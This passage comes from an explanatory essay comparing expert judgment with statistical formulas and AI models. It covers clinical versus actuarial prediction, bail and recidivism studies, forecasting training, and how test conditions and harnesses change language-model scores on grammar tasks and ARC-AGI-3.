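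Meehl's side had little reason to disagree. In *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) contrast ways of combining data, whatever their source, and Wittman's winning scale consisted largely of psychiatrists' ratings. In much of the evidence for the newer tools, the same clinician described the patient and reported how the patient was doing, so a mistaken impression could affect both reports and make them agree. Independent outcome records would give a better test.

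### Does the scoring decide the winner?

Recht argues that statistical rules win "almost by definition" once everyone agrees to judge predictions by their average score. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical records and 30 of them will reoffend. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the best single forecast for all of them is 30%, which scores 0.21. Giving everyone in a group a different forecast adds the square of the gap between that forecast and the group's actual reoffending rate. An expert who says 10% for half the prisoners and 50% for the others, without knowing who is more likely to reoffend, is off by 0.2 for both halves. That adds 0.04, for a score of 0.25.

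The argument explains why it is hard to beat a good formula using the same record. But it assumes that the formula's maker already knows the 30%. In practice the maker has to estimate the rate from past cases, which may be few or out of date, and an expert may happen to estimate it better. Recht notes that rules lose accuracy as populations change and that some medical risk scores stay in use for decades without an update.

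The argument also assumes that the expert sees nothing beyond the record. An expert who learns in an interview which prisoners have a job waiting could in principle score better than 0.21. Since clinicians had extra information in most of the 136 studies, definitions alone can't explain why they so rarely won. The studies were needed to show that this information did not make up for the clinicians' errors.

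*Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004), an online notebook entry last updated in 2025, also questions the research because experiments may not reproduce the natural conditions in which experts judge well. It proposes comparing experts' normal judgments with a formula's on a representative sample of real cases.

### Bail decisions in New York

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) compared American judges with an algorithm. Soon after an arrest, judges decide whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. New York law told them to consider only whether the defendant, if released, would fail to appear in court. The researchers obtained data on 758,027 such cases from 2008 to 2013 and trained an algorithm to predict failures to appear from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record. The judges had this information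 too, and they could also see the defendant. They already had some statistical help as well, in the form of a recommendation from a six-item checklist.

Judges released 48.5% of the defendants the algorithm ranked as the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear in court. This does not prove that the judges predicted badly, because they might have known the risk and thought jail too harsh.

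A more basic difficulty is the selective labels problem. Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if the judges had released them. Suppose young men with gang tattoos are dangerous, judges jail all of them, and the records don't mention tattoos. The data then include outcomes only for young men without tattoos, so an algorithm may wrongly classify the jailed young men as safe to release.

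Kleinberg and colleagues avoided much of the problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. Which judge heard a case depended on who was working that day, so the judges saw similar defendants on average. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants. The researchers knew how these released defendants had behaved, and used the algorithm to choose which of them to jail next. They could then compare the result with what stricter judges had done, without guessing how any jailed person would have behaved.

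The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed a further 6.6% of defendants compared with the most lenient fifth. If they had jailed in order of predicted risk, all of the additional people would have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only about a third did. Jailing these additional people reduced failures to appear by 9.9%. The algorithm could have achieved the same reduction by jailing only a further 2.8% of defendants, or a 20.1% reduction by jailing as many people as the judges did.

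This method would mislead if the lenient judges were unusually good at spotting danger signs that the records leave out. The defendants they released would then be safer than other defendants with similar records. To check, the researchers trained a model on defendants released by lenient judges and used it to predict the behaviour of those released by stricter judges. The predictions matched the outcomes well, which suggests that the lenient judges had no such skill.

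Replacing the judges' rankings completely is harder to evaluate, because the algorithm would also release people whom the judges had jailed. The researchers estimated these people's outcomes from those of similar defendants who had gone free. In the version that Kleinberg and colleagues published in 2018, the algorithm could reduce failures to appear by 24.7%, from 11.3 per 100 defendants to about 8.5, without jailing more people. Alternatively, it could jail 41.9% fewer people without more failures to appear.

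The tattoo example shows why the filled-in outcomes could be wrong. The researchers therefore tried the extreme assumption that everyone the most lenient judges would have jailed would have failed to appear if released. About 58% of the reduction in failures remained. Even at this unfavourable limit, which is of the kind the previous section described, the algorithm would produce roughly 14% fewer failures than the judges at the same jailing rate.

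#### What judges may care about besides the score

Judges may also pursue aims that the algorithm's score leaves out, which Kleinberg and colleagues call omitted payoff bias. A judge may release a defendant who is likely to miss a court date because the judge cares more about violence and thinks the defendant is harmless. The researchers checked other outcomes and found that judges were not accepting more missed court dates in exchange for less violence. At the judges' own release rate, an algorithm trained only to predict failures to appear also reduced arrests for new crimes by 11.1% and arrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13.3%.

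The researchers examined race in a similar way. The algorithm did not use race, but other facts in the record could still have led it to increase the share of people in jail who were black or Hispanic. When they capped the number of detainees from each group at the judges' level, almost all the gain remained.

Kleinberg and colleagues had no data on defendants' jobs or families, which some judges may take into account out of concern for the defendant. For indirect evidence, they turned to a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia that gave eight of 16 judges bail guidelines based on statistical predictions. These judges moved their decisions towards the guidelines. Kleinberg and colleagues reason that judges who were already balancing all their aims well would have ignored the guidelines. This is their weakest argument, because a judge may have had good reasons for the earlier decisions and still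 follow official guidelines, which are easy to defend if a released defendant commits a murder.

The researchers also never asked the judges for a prediction. They inferred each judge's ranking of defendants from decisions to jail or release, on the assumption that judges release people in order of the risk they perceive. The study is therefore strong evidence about bail decisions as judges made them in New York. It leaves open how accurately the same judges could have predicted failures to appear if someone had asked them for probabilities and told them how earlier defendants had behaved. (Even a model of the judges' own past decisions did better than the judges.)

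A replication with 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large counties found similar but smaller gains. Those data did not include the judges' identities, so the researchers could not compare lenient judges with strict ones and had to rely more on filled-in outcomes.

### Which parts of the result survive

The central finding still holds. When a question recurs, has a few possible answers and comes with a usable record, a well-made formula will usually combine the facts at least as well as an unaided expert. Clinicians rarely beat the formulas even when they had more information, and in Goldberg's task, practice with feedback did not enable them to catch up. To account for the formulas' clear wins, poor conditions would have to have lowered clinicians' accuracy by about 10 percentage points in study after study, without affecting the formulas, many of which were crude.

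Studies in which clinicians and formulas tied are weaker evidence for the formulas. Grove and Meehl think it fair to count ties in the formula's favor because formulas usually cost less. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula. Lower cost is a good reason to use the formula if accuracy is equal, but it doesn't show that accuracy would stay equal if the clinicians worked under better conditions.

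Older studies that recorded outcomes only for selected people deserve more doubt, and Kleinberg and colleagues say that the early psychologists largely ignored this problem. Suppose a parole board correctly identifies 20 of 100 prisoners as near-certain to reoffend and keeps them in prison. Its predictions about the 80 it releases may be worthless. A researcher who scores only those 80 will report that the board can't predict reoffending, because the score leaves out the 20 it correctly kept in prison. The same problem affects studies of hired workers and admitted students, and it persists in research on AI. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes new statistical methods by Ben-Michael and colleagues for evaluating systems with data that human decisions have filtered in this way.

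Clinicians do have something to contribute, and Meehl never claimed otherwise. Sawyer's best predictions used clinicians' observations, and someone had to rate the patients before Wittman's scale could add up the ratings.

Better prediction also does not establish that a formula should make the decision. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024), an economics paper, objects that psychologists compared risk assessments and not the resulting treatment decisions. A doctor who predicts "no cancer" for patients with a 20% risk will be right four times out of five, but may still have good reason to order a scan for all of them. Kleinberg and colleagues similarly distinguish bail from sentencing. They chose to study bail because the law ties it to a prediction. A sentence also depends on deterrence, retribution and remorse, so an algorithm that predicts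 reoffending better than a judge would not necessarily pass better sentences.

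## How much better do people judge under better conditions?

Since Holt complained that clinicians had no practice on cases with known outcomes, researchers have varied feedback, information and other conditions and measured the effect on people's judgment. Some of the clearest evidence comes from predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Two teams ran nearly the same test and reached opposite conclusions.

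### Untrained people against a court's risk tool

American courts have used COMPAS, a commercial program that rates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, to assess more than a million people. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, compared it with 400 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Each participant read 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, Florida, and predicted, yes or no, whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. The descriptions gave the defendant's age, sex, current charge and criminal record.

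The participants were right 62% of the time on average, compared with 65% for COMPAS. Individual scores ranged from 38% to 80% (Bansak, *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods*, 2018). Twenty people judged each defendant, and their majority vote was right in 67% of cases. Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) describes this as statistically the same as COMPAS's 65.2%. Dressel and Farid concluded that their results cast doubt on the whole effort to predict reoffending with algorithms.

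Dressel and Farid's conditions helped participants in several ways, as Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues pointed out in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*. The descriptions contained almost nothing except facts that predict reoffending, whereas a judge has to find those facts among victim statements, family history and lawyers' arguments. Participants also learned after each answer whether they had been right, and they earned a $5 bonus on top of a basic $1 payment if they got more than 65% right. Holsinger and colleagues compare the learning during the test to a formula that fits chance patterns in its data. This criticism is weaker, because participants judged each defendant before seeing the outcome.

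### What happened when the conditions changed

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, with 645 online participants and four sets of cases. They randomly assigned participants to receive either feedback after each answer or no feedback. Participants chose a probability from a 30-point scale instead of answering yes or no, and earned a bonus based on their Brier score.

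On the original cases, people were right 64% of the time with feedback and 62% without it. COMPAS was right 65% of the time, and a simple statistical model that the researchers fitted themselves was right 68% of the time. Holsinger and colleagues had expected people to do much worse without feedback, but people's accuracy was only 2 percentage points lower.

Feedback helped far more when people predicted whether the same defendants would be arrested for a violent crime. People scored 60% without it and 83% with it, while COMPAS and the researchers' model both scored 89%. The 89% for COMPAS is unimpressive, because only 11% of the defendants were arrested for a violent crime and answering "no" every time would have scored the same. The researchers repeatedly told all participants the 11% figure, but those without feedback still predicted far too many arrests, while those with feedback gradually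 learned to predict fewer. Much of the 23-point gain may therefore reflect a better sense of how rare violent arrests are rather than a better ability to identify the dangerous defendants.

Lin and colleagues therefore also checked how well each side ranked people by risk. They included only participants who got no feedback, because those with feedback changed how they used the scale as they went along. For this test they used two other sets of cases, with scores from a different risk tool, the LSI-R. When the descriptions gave only age, sex and past arrests, people generally ranked the cases about as well as the statistical model did. They then gave other participants ten risk factors, including education, employment and drug use. This improved the model's ranking but hardly improved people's.

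In one of these sets, 9% of the people went back to prison. The half that participants considered riskiest contained 58% of those who went back, compared with the 50% expected in a random half. The riskiest half according to the LSI-R contained 74%, and the riskiest half according to the researchers' model contained 80%. In the other set, the three figures were closer together, at 57%, 62% and 66%.

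#### Why the two conclusions differ

Dressel and Farid gave participants a few strong facts and immediate feedback, and almost half of the defendants in their test reoffended. Lin and colleagues reproduced their result under those conditions but found that it mostly disappeared under others. So both teams measured accurately, but they disagree about which conditions resemble a court. In Scientific American's *Will Past Criminals Reoffend*, Farid defended the feedback as a substitute for the knowledge that judges and probation officers gain over years of work. But judges may never find out what happened to the people they released or sentenced, so that experience may not teach them what the participants learned in an hour. The results with feedback are therefore better evidence of how well judges could do if courts regularly told them the outcomes than of how well they judge now.

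Neither team tested judges. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021), a paper on such crowdsourcing studies, notes that online participants only make predictions, while experts make decisions. It suggests that the participants' accuracy can still serve as a benchmark for experts.

COMPAS could also have been better, so a tie with it doesn't amount to a tie with the best available formula. The model that Lin and colleagues fitted to 6,214 other defendants from the same county beat COMPAS by 3 points on the original cases. Dressel and Farid themselves found that a formula using only age and number of previous convictions did nearly as well as COMPAS.

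Bansak also treated the share of "yes" votes for each defendant as the crowd's estimate of the probability of reoffending. These estimates had a Brier score of 0.240, barely better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, and both of his statistical models did better. However, Dressel and Farid had asked only for yes or no. If 20 people all think a defendant has a 60% chance of reoffending, all 20 will say yes, and the share of "yes" votes will be 100%. Some of the crowd's apparent overconfidence may therefore come from the form of the question. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for probabilities.

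### Replacing experts with a model of their own judgments

Experts can also be more accurate than their answers suggest because they apply their own knowledge inconsistently. A method called judgmental bootstrapping removes the inconsistency (in statistics, "bootstrapping" usually means something else). It works as follows:

1. An expert rates a set of cases, such as 100 applicants to a university, from facts in numerical form.
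2. A researcher uses linear regression to find the weights on those facts that best reproduce the expert's ratings. The researcher doesn't need to know how the applicants later did.
3. The researcher applies the weights to new applicants and uses the results in place of the expert's ratings.

Suppose an admissions officer's usual way of weighing grades and test scores gives an applicant 70 points, and the applicant later earns 73. Her usual rule misses by 3 points because of things the file doesn't show. But she adds 4 points on a good day and subtracts 4 on a bad one, so she rates the applicant 74 or 66 and misses by 1 or 7, which is 4 on average. The mean squared error rises from 9 to (1 + 49) / 2 = 25. Her good and bad days are unrelated to the applicants' grades, so their effects largely cancel out when the researcher estimates her weights from many ratings. The fitted model comes close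 to her usual rule and misses by about 3.

In *Man versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) tested the method on the 29 psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients by their questionnaire profiles. On average, the psychologists' ratings correlated 0.28 with the actual diagnoses, while the models of their ratings correlated 0.31. For 25 of the 29 psychologists, the model was more accurate than the psychologist. The models also had an advantage on profiles they hadn't been fitted to. When Goldberg built each model from only a tenth of the profiles and tested it on the rest, it beat the psychologist in 72% of comparisons.

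He also used an equation that shows where the gain comes from:

- accuracy of the model = G × Re
- accuracy of the expert = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

Re is how well the best linear formula predicts the outcome, and G is how closely the expert's weights match that formula's. Rs is how consistently the expert follows their own linear rule. C measures whether the expert's departures from that rule reflect real patterns that a linear formula misses.

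With Goldberg's average values, the model's accuracy is 0.68 × 0.46, or about 0.31. The psychologists did not follow their rules perfectly (Rs was 0.77), which lowers the first part of their accuracy to 0.24. Their departures from the rules were slightly useful (C was 0.08) and add about 0.05. The total of 0.29 differs slightly from the 0.28 they actually scored because these are averages over 29 people. So the psychologists saw something their models missed, but their inconsistency lowered their accuracy by more than this raised it.

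Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists worked better than modelling them one at a time. The average correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, and a model of the average correlated 0.33. Averaging cancels individual inconsistency but keeps any useful patterns that the psychologists share, which a linear model loses. But averaging requires 29 people to judge every patient, while a model needs one person to judge some patients once.

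#### What the experts knew

The model contains only the facts and the expert's own judgments, so its extra accuracy seems to reveal knowledge that the expert had but did not fully express. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) asked how much knowledge that really was. For each task, Dawes and Bernard Corrigan had built 10,000 linear models with random weights and averaged their accuracy. They chose only the sign of each weight, so that higher test scores, for example, always counted in a student's favour.

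| What people predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Professors' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Value of ellipses in a laboratory task | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

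The figures are correlations with the true outcome. The models of the judges beat the judges in every row, but random weights did about as well as the models, and equal weights did better than both. The exact weights matter little because formulas that use the same facts in the same direction tend to agree. Even if two facts X and Y are unrelated, X + 2Y correlates 0.8 with 2X + Y.

These results suggest that the experts' useful knowledge was mainly about which facts to look at and whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. The models captured that knowledge but little skill in weighing the facts. Dawes draws a similar conclusion and stresses that formulas depend on people to supply this knowledge. His random models also depended on it, since people had chosen the facts and the sign of each weight.

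In a 1972 study by Einhorn that Dawes describes, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded specific features of each and then rated how severe the disease was overall. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients survived, but a statistical model that used the recorded features did predict survival. The doctors had noticed useful signs but lost that information when they combined it into one rating. Unlike bootstrapping, this model learned from the patients' actual survival, so it also used information that the doctors may not have had.

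The method failed in one study, but the result is disputed. Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to pick out, from 60 firms, the 30 that went bankrupt. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, models of their judgments 72%, and a single ratio, assets to liabilities, 80%. Goldberg then rescaled some of the financial ratios, which had extreme values, and found that 72% of the models were more accurate than the officers they were based on. The result therefore depended on how carefully the researcher built the models, so poor elicitation can also lower the score of a formula derived from people.

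### Following a fixed list before judging

Structured professional judgment leaves the final decision to a person but specifies what that person has to consider. An assessor using the HCR-20, a guide for assessing the risk of violence, rates 20 factors from the patient's history, present condition and future circumstances. The assessor then judges the overall risk as low, moderate or high, without having to add up the ratings. This only partly addresses the problem in Einhorn's study, because the person still combines the facts.

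Unaided clinical judgment predicts sexual reoffending poorly. *Throwing the Baby Out With the Bath Water* (2011), a commentary in a psychiatry and law journal, cites a correlation of about 0.10 between such judgments and later offences, compared with 0.25 to 0.33 for Static-99, an actuarial tool. In *The accuracy of recidivism risk assessments for sexual offenders* (2009), Hanson and Morton-Bourgon combined results from 118 groups of offenders and found that structured judgment was more accurate than unaided judgment but less accurate than actuarial tools.

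Douglas and colleagues' study of violence was more favourable to structured judgment. Gottfredson and Moriarty report in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgments in Criminal Justice Decisions* that final judgments made with the HCR-20 were as strongly related to later violence as the study's other measures. A fixed list therefore seems to help, and may sometimes be enough for assessors to match a formula. The evidence is weaker than the evidence from the feedback experiments, because much of it compares different assessors who judged different offenders. Assessors who use a structured guide may also have better training or better files.

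In a related test by Lin and colleagues, all participants received a short list of relevant facts, which resembles structured judgment, but they still did worse than the model when the list grew longer. They were untrained and had no instructions for rating each factor, so the result is weak evidence about how trained assessors with a good guide would perform.

Some clinicians want to start from an actuarial score and adjust it by judgment. This could be more accurate than either method alone, although the 2011 commentary argues that its accuracy should fall somewhere between the two. Suppose a formula's predictions correlate 0.30 with the outcome, a clinician's correlate 0.10, and the two sets of predictions are uncorrelated. The best weighted combination then correlates √(0.30² + 0.10²), or about 0.32, with the outcome. That is only slightly better than the formula alone, and giving both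 predictions equal weight lowers the correlation to 0.28. The commentary also cites a study in which adding probation officers' judgments to Static-99 did not improve its accuracy.

### Training and teamwork in forecasting

The largest experiments on eliciting human judgment come from the US intelligence research agency's forecasting tournament. Five university groups competed to produce the most accurate probabilities for political and economic events. The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Don Moore, won. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers et al., 2014) describes the methods the project tested in the first two years.

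The project randomly assigned volunteers to different kinds of training. One group took a short course in probability, which taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for common biases. A control group received no training. The project also randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams, where they could share information and question each other's reasons.

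Training and teamwork both improved accuracy. *Superforecasting* (Tetlock and Gardner, 2015) reports that the training course took about an hour and improved accuracy by roughly 10% over the following year. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang et al., 2016) found that training improved accuracy by 6% to 11% over four years of the tournament. Tetlock and Gardner also report that teams were 23% more accurate than individuals in the first year.

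These percentages are reductions in the Brier score, so they can sound larger than they are. Suppose an untrained forecaster scores 0.20, equivalent to giving a probability of about 55% to an event that then happens. A 10% improvement lowers the score to 0.18, equivalent to a forecast of about 58%, and a 23% improvement lowers it to 0.154, or about 61%. Even the smaller gain is worth an hour's training, since few changes to a study would take less effort.

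Part of the team effect comes from extra information. A forecaster whose teammate posts a relevant news article knows more than one who works alone, but may not reason any better. This distinction hardly matters to someone who wants the best human forecast, but it matters in a comparison with AI, because the fair equivalent of a team might be a system with a search tool, or several systems that exchange findings.

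The project also put the top 2% of first-year forecasters, the superforecasters, into teams of their own, and they did far better than everyone else in the second year. Their whole advantage can't be attributed to better conditions, because the project selected them for their first-year results rather than assigning people to these teams at random.

### How much of the distance to a formula disappears

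When a study also tested a formula on the same cases, we can calculate how much of people's shortfall relative to the formula each change removed. In this table, the formula for the defendants is the statistical model that Lin and colleagues fitted, and the formula for the patients is the simple rule that beat Goldberg's judges.

| Change | Score before | Score after | Formula's score | Share of the distance closed |
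|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback, any new arrest | 62% | 64% | 68% | 33% |
| Feedback, violent arrest | 60% | 83% | 89% | 79% |
| Majority vote of 20 people, any new crime | 62% | 67% | 68% | 83% |
| Model of a psychologist's own ratings | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 19% |
| Average of 29 psychologists | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 44% |

The shares are rough, since small errors in the scores can change them a lot, and the majority vote row combines results from two studies. Still, they vary too much to justify a standard correction to human scores. Adding 5 points to every human result would overcorrect for feedback in the first row and correct for less than a quarter of its effect in the second.

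Feedback helped most when people had misjudged how common the outcome was. It helped Goldberg's judges much less, and they still did worse than the rule after practice with feedback. Roughly half the patients in that task were psychotic, so a better sense of the overall rate could not have helped much. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, extra facts helped people little, although the same facts improved the model. Anyone who objects that a study kept information from its human participants therefore needs evidence that people could have used it.

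The gains don't simply add up either. In Goldberg's data, modelling raised the accuracy of single psychologists by 0.03 but lowered the accuracy of their averaged judgments by 0.02, because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency. The forecasting project's gains don't belong in the table because its questions were mostly about one-off events for which no established formula existed. AI systems now answer such questions too, so trained forecasters and teams can be compared with them.

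## How much better do models score when they are tested with more effort?

Models can also score much higher under better conditions. Some early evidence comes from studies of language in which people did better than language models, but the models scored higher when other researchers retested them in a different way. These models are long out of date, so the results are poor evidence of what AI can do now, but they show how much a comparison between people and models can depend on how the models are tested.

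### Nested sentences

In the sentence "The teachers that the boy that the dogs like knows are tired", the verb "are" has to agree with "teachers", nine words earlier. Millière and Rathkopf recount that Lakretz and colleagues tested people and models on such long-distance agreement in 2022, and that people did better. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got no explanation of the task. Lampinen repeated the test in 2023 with a few examples in the models' prompts, to match the people's preparation. The models then did as well as people or better.

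The examples may have taught the models the pattern as well as explaining the task. But the people's training could have done the same for them, so the retest treated models and people more alike than the original test did. The models also handled sentences nested more deeply than any in the human test, though there are no human scores for those sentences to compare with.

### Asking about grammar or measuring it

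Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked two versions of GPT-3 and an early version of ChatGPT whether each of 80 English sentences was grammatically correct, as half of them were. The models saw each sentence ten times and were right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They answered yes 75% of the time, and none of them did better than chance on the ungrammatical sentences. Eighty native speakers who answered the same question did about as well as the models on the grammatical sentences and far better on the ungrammatical ones.

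The conditions differed in several small ways. People pressed one of two keys, while the models could answer in any form. Each person saw only one kind of grammatical problem, but the models were given all eight kinds in a mixed list. The researchers dropped 14 people who failed simple attention checks, such as rejecting "Red is new door the". They had no similar way to filter the models' answers.

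In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) objected that the question also tests whether a model knows what "grammatically correct" means. Many people speak a language well without being able to explain its rules. Hu and colleagues therefore measured the models' knowledge from the probabilities they give to sentences, without asking them anything. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word, and multiplying the probabilities of the words in a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence. For each sentence, the researchers wrote another that differed only in the grammatical feature being tested, and they counted the model as correct if it gave the grammatical version the higher probability.

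The two versions of GPT-3 now had perfect or nearly perfect scores on every kind of problem except sentences with clauses nested inside each other, which people had judged correctly only 47.1% of the time. The lower the probability the models assigned to a sentence relative to its partner, the less often people had accepted it.

In *Reply to Hu et al* (2024), Leivada, Günther and Dentella answered that this was a different task with largely different sentences. They looked for a single probability cut-off that would separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best cut-offs classified only 58% to 60% of the sentences correctly, about the same as the models' original scores.

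An invented example shows how both results can be true. Researchers often use surprisal, the negative logarithm of a sentence's probability, so less probable sentences have higher surprisal. Suppose a short pair has surprisals of 40 for the grammatical version and 46 for the ungrammatical one, and a long pair has 70 and 75. The model ranks both pairs correctly. But the long grammatical sentence is less probable than the short ungrammatical one, so any single cut-off gets at least one of the four sentences wrong. The cut-off penalises the model for sentence length and word rarity, which are unrelated to grammar, so the low scores are weak evidence against Hu and colleagues.

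The critics have a stronger complaint about how people were tested. People judged single sentences while the models compared pairs, and people might also have scored close to 100% if they had compared pairs. The probabilities show that the models had learned something about grammar that the question didn't bring out, but not that they had learned as much as people have.

Hu and colleagues also repeated the original test with the exact wording people had seen, including the instruction to answer with one of two letters. The two versions of GPT-3 stayed close to chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than people. Leivada and colleagues dispute some of the scoring. For example, when one model answered "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", Hu and colleagues counted the final C as a correct answer.

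The answer key was also disputed. It marks "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of participants accepted sentences of that kind. Some of the participants' errors may therefore be disagreements with the key.

#### Which measure is fairer?

Whether to score a model's probabilities or its written answers depends on what the tester wants to know. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives another example in favour of probabilities. A model that has not been trained to follow instructions may be unable to answer a psychological test in the required format, yet still give the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one. A tester who wants to know what the model has learned should count this. But a chatbot user sees only the answer. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2025) add in *Language in vivo vs. in silico* that some commercial models, including GPT-4, do not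 provide probabilities at all.

Dentella and colleagues repeated the original question with newer models on the four hardest kinds of sentence. GPT-4 was right 80% of the time and people 76%. They still see a difference, because GPT-4 was ahead only on the grammatical sentences and changed its answers slightly more often when a sentence was repeated (12.5%, against 9.6% for people). They also warn that GPT-4 may have seen the sentences in training, since they were online before the test. With that caveat, a better model overtook people even though the testers asked the question in the same plain way.

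#### A retest that also changed the human score

Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements*, re-examined a 2024 study in which people had beaten models at reading comprehension. Participants read short statements about who had kissed, avoided or shouted at whom and answered a question. In the original study, people were right 90% of the time. In the retest, people scored 85% if they could look back at the statements and 73% if they could not. Two models that work through a problem before answering, o1-mini and GPT-5, beat both groups.

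Rakshit and colleagues prefer the 73% because people normally understand a sentence without rereading it. But a model has the whole text available while it answers. Taking the text away from people creates an elicitation gap on the human side, so 85% is the better figure to compare with the models' scores. At 85%, people still beat every model in the original study, which supports its verdict on those models. The newer models score above 85%.

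The original scoring had also understated the models' accuracy. In the 2024 study, researchers had marked 840 free-text answers from models as right or wrong. Rakshit and colleagues showed these answers to new raters and changed a mark only if at least 80% of the raters disagreed with it. As a result, 191 answers went from wrong to right and 54 from right to wrong. These changes would raise the share of correct answers by about 16 percentage points.

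### ARC-AGI-3 and the model's memory

A test from 2026 shows the same problem with current models. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced ARC Prize's newest reasoning test, describes a set of simple games on a grid of coloured squares. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. A model's score on each level depends on how many actions it takes:

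level score = (actions a person needed / actions the model needed)²

A model that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25% for a level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. A cap limits the credit for beating people by a wide margin. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first makes up a fifteenth of the score.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The ARC-AGI-3 paper contrasts this with people, who "can solve 100% of the environments". The two figures measure different things, because ten people tried each game and ARC Prize kept it if at least two of them finished. A game that eight people failed could still count towards the human 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game records that the average human tester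 would score 48% on the public games. These are easier than the private games that ARC Prize uses for official scores.

OpenAI also found that the test software deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the software deleted the oldest part of that record too. OpenAI turned on two settings that its own products use, one that keeps the model's reasoning and one that summarises old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

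OpenAI has an interest in showing that official scores understate its models' abilities, but ARC Prize later found a similar effect with GPT-6 Astra and now reports both kinds of score. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

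| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Harness adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Switching harnesses changes the score by at least 25 points in every row that has both scores. Even so, most of the progress since March came from better models, because the best score with the standard harness alone rose by about 70 points.

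#### More effort did not mean more money

The benefit of more reasoning effort also depended on the harness in GPT-6 Astra's results. Raising the effort from low to maximum increased the model's score from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness, but only from 98.0% to 98.6% with the adapted one. The extra reasoning seems to have made up for missing memory, and to have been hardly needed when the model could remember its earlier reasoning. Someone who tested reasoning effort with only one of the harnesses would have badly misjudged how much it matters in general.

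ARC Prize also spent less to get the higher score, about $19,000 for 99.9% compared with about $26,000 for 62.7%. The better conditions came from knowing which settings suited the model, so spending more on the standard test would not have replaced that knowledge.

#### Which score belongs beside the human one?

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, cites the 99.9% figure. ARC Prize regards the two harnesses as measuring different things. The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, which makes the models easier to compare. The adapted harness measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it.

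The adapted score is better for comparing the model with people. A person on the fiftieth move of a game remembers what they worked out on the tenth, but under the standard harness, the model loses much of that memory. The two settings OpenAI turned on give the model no hints about the games.

Other harnesses include human help. ARC Prize had researchers build harnesses around a few of the public games and then tested them on the rest. On a version of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% alone and 97.1% with such a harness. On another game it scored 0.0% with or without one. The high score depended heavily on strategies that the researchers had built in, so comparing it with a first-time player's score would be misleading. ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in a harness that let it write and run its own programs. The human testers did not even have a notepad, so ARC Prize treats those results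 as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

The human baseline needs to be interpreted just as carefully. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public who were not selected for puzzle skill. They earned $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they completed, and tried about nine games each. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it, so it excludes everyone who got stuck. With the adapted harness, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels.

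The model therefore does better than a typical successful newcomer, and beats the average tester by more. Nobody has tested whether practised players with a notepad and more time would do as well as the model.

### How old are the models that researchers test?

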